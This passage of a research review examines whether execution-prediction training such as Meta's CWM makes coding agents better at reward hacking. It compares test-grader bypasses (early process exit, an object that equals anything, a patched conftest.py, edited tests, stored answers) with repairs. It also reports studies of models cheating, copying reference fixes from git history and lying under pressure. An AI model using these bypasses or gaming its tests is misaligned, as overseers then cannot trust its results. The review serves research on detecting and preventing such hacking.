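| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% of 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% of 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% of 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% of 96 |

Many of these violations involved reading the reference solution in the project's git history, which records past and sometimes future changes. Like o3's copying of answers from a grader file, this is an exploit but not normally a test bypass, and it takes little knowledge of how the tests run.

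The fall in the latest models seems to be real. When Luo and colleagues restricted Fable 5 to the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, its rate was still 67%. But they didn't equalise access to the internet or git history across models, so differences in access, rather than disposition, may explain part of the fall. Phan and colleagues, who also looked for agents seeking out reference fixes in software tasks, found similar rates of 10% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Among other current models, the rates were 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 15% for Grok 4.7, 50% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 53% for Kimi K3. A low rate in software doesn't imply a low rate elsewhere, since Astra cheated in 47% of cases on average across the benchmark's ten categories.

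### The five bypasses compared

The simplest bypasses appear to be the most common in these studies. Agents that could edit a test or store an answer usually did so, and neither requires much knowledge of the harness. This counts against the stronger form of the first premise, at least for 2025 models that could see their tests. The evidence is less informative about well-defended graders, because edits and stored answers stop working once the tests are restored and the inputs randomised. The bypasses that remain are more likely to depend on details of execution.

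| Bypass | Link broken | What the agent has to predict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early process exit | The process reached the end of the tests (steps 5 and 6) | Nothing catches the exit, and the runner checks only the status | Require a report that the expected number of tests ran and passed |
| Overridden equality | The comparison is between ordinary values (step 3) | The test compares the returned object directly | Check exact types and compare plain data in a separate process |
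| Patched configuration | The record matches what happened (step 4) | The grader runs pytest, keeps new files and believes the report | Grade in a clean copy and accept only intended source changes |
| Edited or deleted tests | The tests are the designer's own (all steps) | The grader runs the agent's copy of the tests | Run the designer's tests in the clean copy |
| Special-cased outputs | A few inputs stand in for all (step 7) | Which inputs the grader uses, and almost nothing about the harness | Use hidden and randomised inputs |

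## Whether execution-prediction training teaches models about graders

The second premise of the dual-use argument is that execution-prediction training makes a model better at predicting the facts about graders that test bypasses depend on. Nobody appears to have tested this fairly by comparing matched models trained with and without execution records, so the existing evidence is indirect. It concerns what CWM's training data contain, how well CWM simulates programs and predicts real tests, and whether prediction training helps agents because the predictions are right.

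### What the training data show about each bypass

The table compares the facts behind each bypass with Meta's description of CWM's function traces and agent trajectories. The comparison is an inference from that description, because Meta hasn't published a search of the data for these patterns or a test of what the model learned from them.

| Bypass | Function traces show | Agent trajectories show | Neither shows |
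|---|---|---|---|
| Early process exit | The exception that `sys.exit` raises, if a traced function calls it | Test output, and an exit status if the agent prints one | Whether the grader checks anything besides the status |
| Overridden equality | Comparisons, calls to `__eq__` methods written in Python, and failed assertions | Printed passes and failures | Whether hidden tests compare the returned object directly |
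| Patched configuration | Nothing about the file or pytest's hooks | Any edit to `conftest.py` and the test output that follows | Whether the grader keeps the agent's file |
| Edited or deleted tests | Nothing about the edit | Any edit to a test and the output that follows | Whether the grader runs the agent's copy |
| Special-cased outputs | Branches on particular inputs, and the values they return | Visible tests and their expected answers | The hidden inputs |

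The last column lists facts about one particular grader. Execution records can teach a model how Python and pytest behave in general, but not whether the next grader will restore `conftest.py`. An agent could learn that by reading the grader's code, and general knowledge of Python and pytest would then help it work out the consequences. The premise is therefore most plausible for graders that the agent can read but can't easily run. That is a fairly narrow set of cases. One example is a task that includes the grading script but allows only one submission.

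During reinforcement learning, Meta's execution service also gave CWM exit codes, along with printed output, error messages and the state of the environment, according to *CWM*. However, the updates trained the model only on tokens it had generated, so they trained it to respond to exit codes more than to predict them.

Meta's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models supports treating function traces and agent trajectories separately. Adding function traces barely changed the model's average error in predicting the text of agent runs (0.37 before, 0.38 after; lower is better). Adding agent trajectories then reduced it to 0.29. If function traces taught much about how test runs look in a terminal, adding them should have reduced the error too.

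Looking for a bypass also reverses the prediction task, because the agent starts with the desired verdict and has to find a submission that produces it. CruxEval includes a simple version of this problem, in which the model is given a function and its output and has to supply an input. Adding traces raised accuracy on that version from 45.8% to 51.5%, far less than the 29-point gain in predicting outputs. Adding trajectories raised it to 54.8%. The smaller differences could be noise, but training to predict execution seems to transfer only partly to finding inputs.

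### Where CWM's traces go wrong

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) had CWM write out full traces of short programs and checked the final answers. CWM was right on 85.0% of 800 CruxEval problems and 91.4% of 723 problems from HumanEval, another set of short Python functions. Meta reports a higher CruxEval figure, 94.3%, probably because it prompted the model differently.

Some failures occurred because the trace used up its budget of 8,000 tokens before reaching the end of the program, which can happen when a loop runs many times. This affected 0.8% of the CruxEval problems and 4.1% of the HumanEval problems.

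Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the errors. To check whether the programs were just harder, Rahmani built chains of simple functions, each applied to the result of the one before. CWM got every chain of five right on numbers, lists and other non-string types, although there were only ten chains per type. On strings, accuracy fell from 75% for chains of two to 25% for chains of five. CWM averaged 95.3% on those string functions individually, so if its errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the chains of five right.

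Rahmani attributes the errors to tokenization, because the same characters can form different tokens in different places. The separator `-.` is one token on its own, but inside the string `a-.-.b` the tokenizer divides the characters differently and that token never appears, so CWM fails to split the string at the right place. This explanation fits the errors, but the experiment didn't try a different tokenizer. Another part of the problem was that some intermediate results were computed within a single line of code and not stored in variables. When Rahmani rewrote the failing programs to store them, CruxEval accuracy rose to 90.4%.

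Rahmani tested CWM on longer programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. CWM did well on short sequences, but its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Usually it had written the wrong next line of code, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM still gave the right final values 90% of the time after 128 steps. These programs have no branches or loops, so the next line is always the next one in the file. CWM was therefore miscopying one of many similar lines, and these errors are little evidence of whether it can work out which branch a program will take.

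These weaknesses affect some graders more than others. The toy grader compares short lists of whole numbers, which CWM handles well. Meta's reward scripts read a printed test log, so predicting their result means predicting text. A complete pytest run also executes far more code than a trace of 8,000 tokens could hold, so an agent can't realistically predict it line by line and has to rely on general rules. One such rule is that pytest records a failure when a test raises `SystemExit`. Function traces are a poor source of these rules because they mostly leave out pytest's own code.

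### Predicting the outcome of real tests

The most direct measurement so far is in Bogomolov and Zharov's *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (2026). They took tests from SWE-bench Verified that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, ran them on both versions of the code, and recorded the results, which gave 435 examples from real Python projects. Twelve models then predicted whether each test would pass, which type of exception a failing test would raise, how much time and memory it would need, and which functions and lines would use the most.

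The models saw the test and up to 500,000 characters of the project's code. Bogomolov and Zharov made sure the code included every function that ran. An agent would normally have to find those functions itself, so this setup made prediction easier.

In the table, precision is the share of predicted failures that were actual failures, and recall is the share of actual failures that the model predicted. F1 combines the two. The accuracy column is calculated from the published figures, which are consistent with a set of 200 failing and 235 passing tests.

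| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.987 | 0.735 | 0.842 | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.773 | 0.495 | 0.604 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.821 | 0.345 | 0.486 | 66% |
| CWM | 0.636 | 0.210 | 0.316 | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.145 | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.833 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 55% |
| Always answering "pass" | none | 0 | 0 | 54% |
| Always answering "fail" | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 | 46% |

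CWM predicted 66 failures, of which 42 were real, and missed another 158 real failures. That is only slightly better than always answering "pass". The F1 scores also need careful interpretation, because always answering "fail" would score higher than every model except GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 does predict these outcomes quite well, though, and newer models may do better.

CWM found more failures than either Qwen3 model, one of which has about seven times as many parameters, which is mild evidence that execution-prediction training helps. But CWM also went through reinforcement learning that taught it to reason before answering, while the two Qwen3 models are versions tuned to follow instructions. Either this difference or the execution-prediction training could explain the result. CWM may also have been at a disadvantage, because it had to give a short explanation and a set of answers in JSON instead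 of the traces it was trained to write. Bogomolov and Zharov did not try other ways of prompting.

Nearly all the models leaned towards predicting a pass. Bogomolov and Zharov attribute this to a tendency to follow what the names and comments in code suggest instead of how the code works. Leaning towards "pass" could also make a model look good at predicting bypasses when it isn't. A model that always answers "pass" is right about every successful bypass, including the object that compares equal to anything. Its errors would show up only on attempts that fail, such as `sys.exit(0)` under pytest.

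The study contains no deliberate bypasses. Most of its failing examples are programs with a known bug, and its passing examples are the same programs after the fix. A model could therefore do well by judging whether the code is correct, without understanding the test harness. Since the projects are public, a model might also remember the fix. Meta excluded SWE-bench projects from CWM's agent trajectories, so CWM may have had less opportunity to memorize fixes than some of the other models.

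The resource predictions are a rough test of whether models learn what their training records contain. CWM's traces don't record time or memory. Its time estimates were the worst of the twelve models. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, they were off by a factor of about 65, compared with about 4 for GPT-5.4. In 247 cases CWM's output was zero milliseconds, with an explanation that it couldn't calculate the time. Its memory estimates were off by a factor of about 10 and ranked second to last.

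However, CWM was also bad at identifying which functions run, even though its traces record this. Only 14% of the functions it listed as the slowest had run, compared with 22% for Qwen3-30B and 33% for the best model. The answer format may partly explain this, because the study required full function names and CWM's traces show lines of source code. Bogomolov and Zharov conclude that CWM's skill at generating and reasoning about code doesn't carry over to reasoning about whole software projects.

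### Whether the content of the predictions matters

An agent may improve after prediction training without having learned how its environment works. Two experiments tested whether agents outside software engineering had learned this, and their results seem at first to disagree.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, trained models to predict the text an environment returns after an action. Each model reasoned about the action and wrote a prediction. An embedding model then turned the prediction and the real text into numbers, which lie closer together when the meanings are more similar. The reward was 1 if the two texts were close enough by this measure and 0 otherwise. Completing tasks earned no reward.

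This training raised success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, from 13.0% to 32.6%. On τ² Bench, where an agent handles customer-service problems with software tools, a different model improved from 31.9% to 38.8%, and its share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Control runs that used the same data and training budget but rewarded only correct formatting reached 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ² Bench. Yu and colleagues concluded that the gains came from learning about the environment.

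In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeated the ALFWorld experiment with different controls. In one, they compared each prediction with a real observation from an unrelated moment in the data, which rewarded the model for predicting the wrong content. In another, they ignored the prediction and set the reward by a coin flip. They let each agent try every task 64 times and measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how many tasks the agent solved at least once.

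Both teams trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and these results come from the version of ALFWorld that gives the agent a list of allowed actions:

| What earned the reward | One attempt, Yu and colleagues | One attempt, Che and colleagues | Solved within 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| Matching the true observation | 32.6% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
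| Correct format only | 15.1% | | | |
| Matching an unrelated observation | | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| A coin flip | | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

The last two columns are from Che and colleagues. Training on unrelated observations made the model much worse at prediction, but the model kept about 89% of the gain in single-attempt success. In the coin-flip condition, the model kept about 73% of that gain and solved the most tasks within 64 attempts.

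Both results can be true, partly because the controls probably changed the models by very different amounts. If 98% of a model's answers already have the right format, about 85% of groups of eight will have identical rewards, so the model soon stops learning from a format-only reward. Coin-flip rewards are identical in fewer than 1% of groups, so the model keeps changing. Yu and colleagues' control therefore rules out formatting and exposure to the data as the main cause, but not the effects of continued training on a reward that varies.

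Oddly, coin-flip training helps even though a coin flip favours no kind of answer on average. Che and colleagues found that the trained models compared possible actions more often and got stuck less. The share of steps spent repeating the same cycle fell from 24.7% to 1.9% after coin-flip training. The researchers attribute this broadly to the optimization process but don't identify the exact cause.

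The benefit of correct content also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. It was clearest on a single attempt, and the advantage over unrelated content had disappeared by eight attempts. When Che and colleagues took away the list of allowed actions, the agent trained on correct observations solved 52.9% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 70.8% for unrelated observations and 74.1% for coin flips. The order was the same on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, but the differences were only a few points.

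Correct content did improve prediction. On ScienceWorld, the model trained on true observations predicted correctly 71.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the one trained on unrelated observations. This supports the second premise in a general way, since that premise is about prediction. Che and colleagues question the further inference that an agent behaves differently because it predicts better.

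That inference would be just as risky in a study of reward hacking. If a code agent bypasses tests more often after training on execution traces, it might have learned how graders execute. Or it might have started to try a wider range of submissions, some of which happen to pass. GRPO could then reinforce those passes, so the training would increase bypasses even if it taught the model nothing about graders.

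A good control for separating these explanations would be a second copy of the same model, trained with the same method and amount of data but on traces that belong to other programs. An untrained model can't separate them, and neither can a format-only control that barely changes the model. If bypasses rose equally in both trained copies, knowledge of execution would not be the cause. If they rose only in the copy trained on correct traces, the knowledge explanation would be much stronger, especially if that copy also predicted verdicts better.

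These results may not apply directly to CWM, because they come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on tasks that involve no code or test harness. CWM also learned from traces by predicting the exact next token, while the main experiments used reinforcement learning. The training method can make a large difference. When Yu and colleagues trained the ALFWorld model to reproduce each observation word for word, its success fell from 13.0% to 2.8%. Che and colleagues tested a method closer to CWM's, in which a teacher model supervised every token, and again found only a small benefit from correct content (29.3% against 26.7% on a single attempt). But they also cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning. Correct content may matter more when a task depends on tracking an exact state, as some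 bypasses do.

Models can also reward-hack the prediction training itself. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge score the predictions from 0 to 1, and found that it sometimes rewarded predictions that exploited the scoring. ALFWorld success fell to 3.6%. The reward hacking came from a flaw in the judge, not from a better understanding of program execution.

### Meta's preparedness assessment of CWM

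Before releasing CWM, Meta tested it for dangerous capabilities and some undesirable tendencies. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three other open models. The cybersecurity results are the most relevant, because finding a flaw in how a program runs resembles finding a bypass in a grader.

| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
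|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity knowledge questions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Cybench hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Average steps completed on Hack The Box machines | 41.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Meta's own software exploitation challenges solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Honesty under pressure | 44.8% | 87.3% | 48.4% | 49.8% |

For the hacking tasks, each model could run shell commands and Python code and had ten 15-minute attempts. None of the models took over any of the ten Hack The Box machines, practice targets for security training. Song and colleagues describe CWM's cybersecurity performance as comparable to or below that of the other models. That is fair overall, although CWM beat Llama 4 Maverick on Cybench and scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b on the knowledge questions. The results do not suggest that execution-prediction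 training made CWM unusually good at exploiting software.

The honesty score is the only published result on CWM's tendencies. It comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. CWM's score rose to 55.5% when the judge could also read its reasoning, because its reasoning often contained the truth when its answer didn't. A low score might suggest that an agent would be less likely to disclose a bypass, but MASK doesn't measure whether the agent would use one.

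Song and colleagues also tested whether CWM resists correction or seeks power. They found nothing concerning, but withheld the results because they thought the methods were too immature to support an interpretation. They report no test of reward hacking, so the assessment can't show whether CWM bypasses tests more or less often than other models.

Even a published hack rate for all four models wouldn't show the effect of the traces, because the models differ in other ways. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as CWM, and all four models differ in their training data and post-training. To isolate the effect, we would need to know how CWM would have scored without execution-prediction training. CWM solved ten Cybench challenges, but a version without that training might have solved six or fourteen, so we can't tell whether the training helped or did harm.

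The open weights don't solve this problem, because every version of CWM that Meta released was trained on the traces and agent trajectories. The earliest comes from the end of mid-training. For a comparison, researchers would have to train a matching model without those data, as Meta did at 8 billion parameters, and test both for bypasses.

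## Whether a better model of the grader leads to more exploitation

Even if execution-prediction training improves a model's predictions about graders, bypasses will become more common only if better predictions let the agent find them with fewer submissions and the agent then uses the ones it finds. These are the third and fourth premises of the dual-use argument.

In the earlier search example, one idea in a hundred was a bypass. On a better-defended grader, perhaps only 1 candidate in 1,000 works, so blind search needs about 1,000 runs on average to find one. Suppose a predictor approves 90% of the candidates that work and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 candidates, it approves 90 that work and 1,998 that don't. If the agent submits only approved candidates, about 1 in 23 of its submissions works.

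The effect on training is just as large. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one working bypass rises from 1.6% to 51%.

These figures assume that every attempt is a search for a bypass, that the candidates are independent, and that thinking of them costs nothing. The last assumption is demanding, because the agent has to consider about 48 candidates per attempt to find one that the predictor approves. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

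| Search | Average runs to find a bypass | Chance of at least one in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| With the predictor | 23 | 51% |
| Predictor recognises every working bypass | 21 | 54% |
| Predictor wrongly approves 0.2%, not 2% | 3.2 | over 99% |
| Agent considers only five candidates per attempt | about 230 | 7% |
| Agent looks for a bypass in one attempt in ten | about 230 | 7% |

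In the fifth row, the agent makes an honest attempt if the predictor approves none of its five candidates. The predictor's errors may also be correlated. If it wrongly predicts that `sys.exit(0)` passes under pytest, it will approve every version of that trick, so all 16 attempts could fail for the same reason.

Wrong approvals matter much more than missed bypasses here, and current models make many of them. In Bogomolov and Zharov's study of real tests, GPT-5.5 predicted a pass for 99% of the passing examples and 26.5% of the failing ones. With those error rates, the agent would need about 270 runs instead of 1,000. CWM predicted a pass for 90% of the passing examples and 79% of the failing ones, which would reduce the number only to about 880. Those examples were ordinary fixes and bugs, so error rates on bypasses could be higher or lower. Still, no model in that study came close to wrongly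 approving only 2%.

### The PRIME study

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how a model's reasoning about its grader relates to hacking. PRIME, as they abbreviate it, is a learned capability with three parts: judging whether a submission solves the task, predicting whether the training grader will accept it, and identifying ways to gain reward without solving the task. This capability is very close to test-harness modelling combined with a judgement of correctness, and they describe it as dual-use.

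The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,200 programming problems from CodeContests. The model saw each problem but not its tests, and the prompt didn't mention the grader's weaknesses. The training grader was an incomplete set of pytest tests with three known weaknesses: overridden equality, `sys.exit` and a submitted `conftest.py`. The reward was the share of tests passed. A complete grader measured correctness but didn't affect training. They counted a submission as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the training grader and under 10% on the complete one.

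Ordinary pytest records a failure when a test raises `SystemExit`, so either their harness handled exits differently or their `sys.exit` label also covers other ways of ending the process. One such way is `os._exit(0)`, which ends the process immediately without raising an exception for pytest to catch. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a trained Gemma model usually submitted that call as its entire solution.

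During Beigi and colleagues' training, the pass rate on the weak grader rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete grader peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12% as the hack rate rose to about 65%. The model lost much of its real programming ability as it came to rely on bypasses.

To track the three abilities, Beigi and colleagues assembled a fixed set of tasks and submissions, including correct programs, partly correct ones, hacks and ordinary failures. At each checkpoint they asked the model three questions about each submission, and two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. They also looked for the same abilities in the model's activations. The steps at which each measure crossed a fixed threshold were:

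| Ability | Question to the model | Onset in answers | Onset in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | Does this submission solve the task? | step 27 | step 22 |
| Predicting the grader | Would a limited evaluator accept it? | step 47 | step 43 |
| Reasoning about exploits | How could it pass but fail the task? | step 103 | step 96 |

Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began near step 164, well after all three abilities had appeared.

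This is weaker evidence than it looks that a model first learns how its grader works and then exploits it, because the scores don't measure whether the model was right. The scoring instructions give high marks for a clear prediction tied to a specific feature of the evaluator, even if the prediction is wrong. At step 40, after the score for judging correctness had crossed its threshold, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of the hacks in the fixed set as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the output was wrong.

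The questions may also prompt the reasoning they are meant to measure. The second describes "a limited proxy evaluator, such as an incomplete test harness", and the third asks how the submission could pass without solving the task. A model that had never considered its grader would learn from these questions that the grader has gaps. About a third of the exploit reasoning in the answers was missing from the reasoning the model wrote during training. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that written reasoning understates what the model knows, but the questions themselves could have produced some of the difference.

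Their own example also complicates the order of events, because the model used a bypass long before it could explain it. On a sorting task, the model returned `sorted()` at step 20. At step 40 it returned an object that equals anything, reasoning that this ensured equality with the target. By step 80 it was unsure whether the trick counted, and at step 140 it wrote that the object didn't sort anything but that the tests would accept it. Trial and error could have found the trick, with the explanation coming later, and hacks can earn reward even when they are too rare to count as sustained hacking.

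### Forecasting hacking

Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of hacks in the fixed set for which all three answers scored 4 or 5. This share crossed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

Any measure that rises during training will tend to predict another that rises later, so they also compared checkpoints with similar current hack rates. Across 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, the hack rates 20 steps later were:

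| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The study's most convincing result is that a model that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than one that already hacked often but had a low score. A developer could use such a score as a warning even without knowing why it works. But checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 separate tests.

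The score may not be specific to predicting graders. It also correlated strongly (0.87) with the rate of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Knowing how pytest behaves doesn't help a model answer those questions, so at least part of the score probably reflects a broader change that comes with learning to hack.

### Changing the reward

At step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward, without telling the model that anything had changed. In the rows where one weakness stays open, the hack rate includes only hacks that exploit that weakness.

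| Reward after step 180 | Later hack rate | PRIME score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Same weak grader | rises towards 65% | 78% |
| Weak grader, only overridden equality left open | 61% | – |
| Weak grader, only `conftest.py` left open | 54% | – |
| Weak grader, only `sys.exit` left open | 49% | – |
| All three weaknesses closed | – | 73% |
| Complete grader | 3% | 71% |
| A random number from 0 to 1 | 4–7% | about 15% |

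The comparison between the weak grader and the complete one bears on the fourth premise. The scores ended seven points apart, but the hack rates differed by about 60 points. Being able to explain a bypass was evidently not enough to make the model use it, and the reward accounted for most of the difference in hack rates.

When only one weakness was left open, the model switched to it, and hacks exploiting it made up 85–91% of all hacks. The model's answers about that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before those hacks became common. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the model adapts its reasoning to whichever weakness still earns reward. But it had no access to the new grader's code and could learn about the change only from the rewards for its own submissions, so this result doesn't show the saving in submissions that the third premise describes.

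In another branch, the model trained for 80 steps with the complete grader, which cut hacking to 3%. When training returned to the weak grader, sustained hacking came back within 22 steps, compared with 164 from the start of training. Beigi and colleagues note that the score had stayed high throughout, which fits the idea that the model kept the capability but stopped using it. But the remaining 3% could also explain the fast return. In a group of 16, a 3% hack rate gives a 39% chance of at least one hack, so GRPO would have had bypasses to reinforce almost immediately, whether or not the model represented why they worked. Under either explanation, a short period of accurate reward suppresses hacking but does not prevent its return.

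The effect of the random reward is harder to interpret. It lowered the score from 74% to about 15% within 70 steps. A model is unlikely to forget so quickly how Python compares objects, so the score probably depends partly on how willing the model is to discuss gaps in a grader, which can change faster than its knowledge.

### Removing the PRIME directions

Correlations and reward changes can't show whether the model uses this reasoning when it hacks. Beigi and colleagues tested that by editing its activations. For each ability, they averaged the activations on questions where the model's answer scored 4 or 5, then subtracted the average where it scored 0 or 1. The difference is a direction *v*. They removed it from an activation *h* by computing

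h − α (v · h / ‖v‖²) v,

which deletes the part of *h* along *v* when α is 1.

Removing all three directions cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, and adding them increased it. Removing them barely changed accuracy on coding problems with no grader involved (from 61% to 59%), whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered it to 44%. So the hack rate didn't fall simply because the model got worse at programming.

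Removing the directions suppressed hacks, but it also reduced partly correct solutions, which pass the weak grader but only some of the complete one, and increased ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues therefore describe the directions as involved in behaviour that depends on the evaluator and don't recommend removing them as a fix. If the model started near its 65% ceiling, it would still have hacked about 39% of the time after the removal, so many of the bypasses may not need these directions, and some may be habits.

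Beigi and colleagues also repeated the training with other models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 10% and had a hack rate of 8%, while a 7-billion-parameter version reached 62% and 48%. This is a weak test of the third premise, because a very small model may be bad at everything involved. The comparison with Llama 3 is more informative. Its instruction-tuned version scored much higher than its base version (82% against 65%), but its hack rate of 48% was within the range for base models of similar size. They suggest that safety training partly suppressed the hacking. Instruction tuning could also have made the model better at answering the questions.

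### When the bypass costs nothing to find

A more direct way to test the fourth premise is to give agents a working bypass, so that differences in searching no longer matter. Hu and colleagues did something close to this. They took two models that had learned to hack during training and showed their passing submissions to 14 other models as reference code. The submissions came from other problems, and the receiving models' instructions didn't mention hacking. With ten references, these were some of the rates of confirmed hacks:

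| Model | References mainly using `conftest.py` | References mainly using early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

All of these models received the same bypasses, but how often they used them ranged from almost never to most of the time. In Bogomolov and Zharov's study, GPT-5.5 predicted real test outcomes much better than Claude Opus 4.7 but hardly ever copied the bypass. A model's skill at predicting graders is therefore a weak indicator of whether it will use a bypass it has already been given.

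Hu and colleagues think `conftest.py` spread more easily because it looks like reusable test infrastructure, while a bare exit call has no apparent connection to the task. Some models may have copied the file without realising what it did. That would bypass the tests without any test-harness modelling, and a model that understood the file better might have been less likely to copy it.

The fourth premise requires that models earn reward for passing, and these models didn't. Hu and colleagues also trained four models with a prompt that described three bypasses, and rewarded them for passing the weak grader. All four learned to hack, and prompts that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. Easy bypasses combined with reward for passing do seem to produce hacking, at least in small open models.

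Among finished commercial models, more capability doesn't reliably mean more hacking. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they solved more problems, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a clear outlier, with an unusually high hacking rate on unambiguous problems. This evidence is only indirect, because solving problems is a different skill from predicting graders, but it is a reason not to assume that a more skilled agent will exploit its grader more.

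### The missing experiment

To test the dual-use argument, researchers would have to vary what a model knows about execution while keeping the reward the same. Beigi and colleagues instead varied the reward in their main experiments, and their models learned from verdicts, with no added training on execution. A rise in a model's score during this training therefore can't show how training on execution traces would affect it.

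Hu and colleagues came closer in their second training setting. They first trained models on invented documents about how code runs and how the tests work, then used reinforcement learning with a weak pytest grader and prompts that didn't mention hacking. All four models learned to hack, but in different ways. Gemma and Llama mostly used early exit, while the larger Qwen model mostly used `conftest.py`. Agents trained with only the documents or only reinforcement learning spread almost no hacks to other models, which suggests that they produced few. Repeating the experiment with execution traces instead of the documents would test the second and third premises.

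It isn't clear how much the prior knowledge matters, however. Beigi and colleagues' Qwen model reached a 65% hack rate without any such documents, on problems from the same general source and with the same three kinds of bypass. Hu and colleagues used only hard problems and rewarded a submission only if it passed every test, while Beigi and colleagues gave partial credit. Partial credit gives GRPO something to learn from even when no attempt passes everything, which may have kept their model changing long enough to find a bypass. The missing experiment would therefore need to keep everything about the reinforcement learning the same and vary only the starting point:

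| Starting point | Additional training data |
|---|---|
| True traces | Programs, each followed by the trace it really produces |
| Mismatched traces | The same programs, each followed by another program's trace in the same format |
| Ordinary code | The same number of tokens of code without traces |

All three models would start from the same checkpoint, which should probably have at least 7 billion parameters, given how little the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned. Comparing the model trained on true traces with the one trained on mismatched traces would test whether the content of the traces matters. In the household-task experiments, most of the benefit remained when the content was wrong. But mismatched traces could also teach the model false things about Python, so if the model trained on true traces found more bypasses, that could be because true traces helped or because mismatched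 ones did damage. The model trained on ordinary code is needed to distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers would have to remove examples of bypasses from all three datasets. *Countdown-Code* reports that even a trace of hacking in the fine-tuning demonstrations made otherwise robust models hack during later reinforcement learning. Records of agents at work are a particular risk, since a few weakened tests in only one dataset could produce a difference unrelated to predicting execution.

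Before the reinforcement learning, each model would predict the verdicts of unfamiliar graders, including those on bypasses that fail. If true traces didn't improve these predictions, a later difference in hacking would need another explanation.

In a separate test, researchers could ask each model to find a bypass for a grader it can read, with a fixed number of submissions. Because the goal would be explicit, a difference between models would mostly reflect skill. The third premise concerns how many submissions each model needs, which neither Beigi and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues measured.

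The last step would be to train all three models on a weak grader, with the same problems, prompts, group size and number of steps. The grader should have one weakness that an agent can find only by working out how the harness executes, preferably one that nobody has described online. It should also have a simple weakness, such as fixed visible inputs whose answers an agent can store. If knowledge of execution is the cause, true traces should increase use of the first weakness but have little effect on use of the second. If use of both increases equally, a general change in the model's willingness to hack would be a better explanation.

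Researchers can separate skill from willingness further by recording failed attempts. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, a study of how to detect reward hacking, labelled 173,561 records of Qwen3-8B solving programming problems. Their labels distinguish an attempted shortcut from one that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The main prompts told the model to pass by any means necessary, so the number of attempts isn't a natural rate, but the success rates are striking:

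| Training data | Attempted shortcuts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could edit the tests | 11,003 | 294 | 2.7% |
| Tests were read-only | 15,326 | 12,036 | 79% |

When the model could edit the tests, it often tried to but almost always failed. When the tests were read-only, it mostly stored the visible answers, which usually worked. In the missing experiment, better prediction should raise the success rate per attempt, while a greater willingness to hack should raise the number of attempts, so a hack rate that counts only successes could not separate the two effects.

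### Why one run per model isn't enough

Changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training, can lead to very different outcomes in reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on simple Python problems, with one test visible in the prompt and the rest hidden. Passing the visible test earned a reward of 1, minus a small penalty for long code. They trained the model ten times with different seeds, then ten more times with an added penalty from a detector that uses the model's activations.

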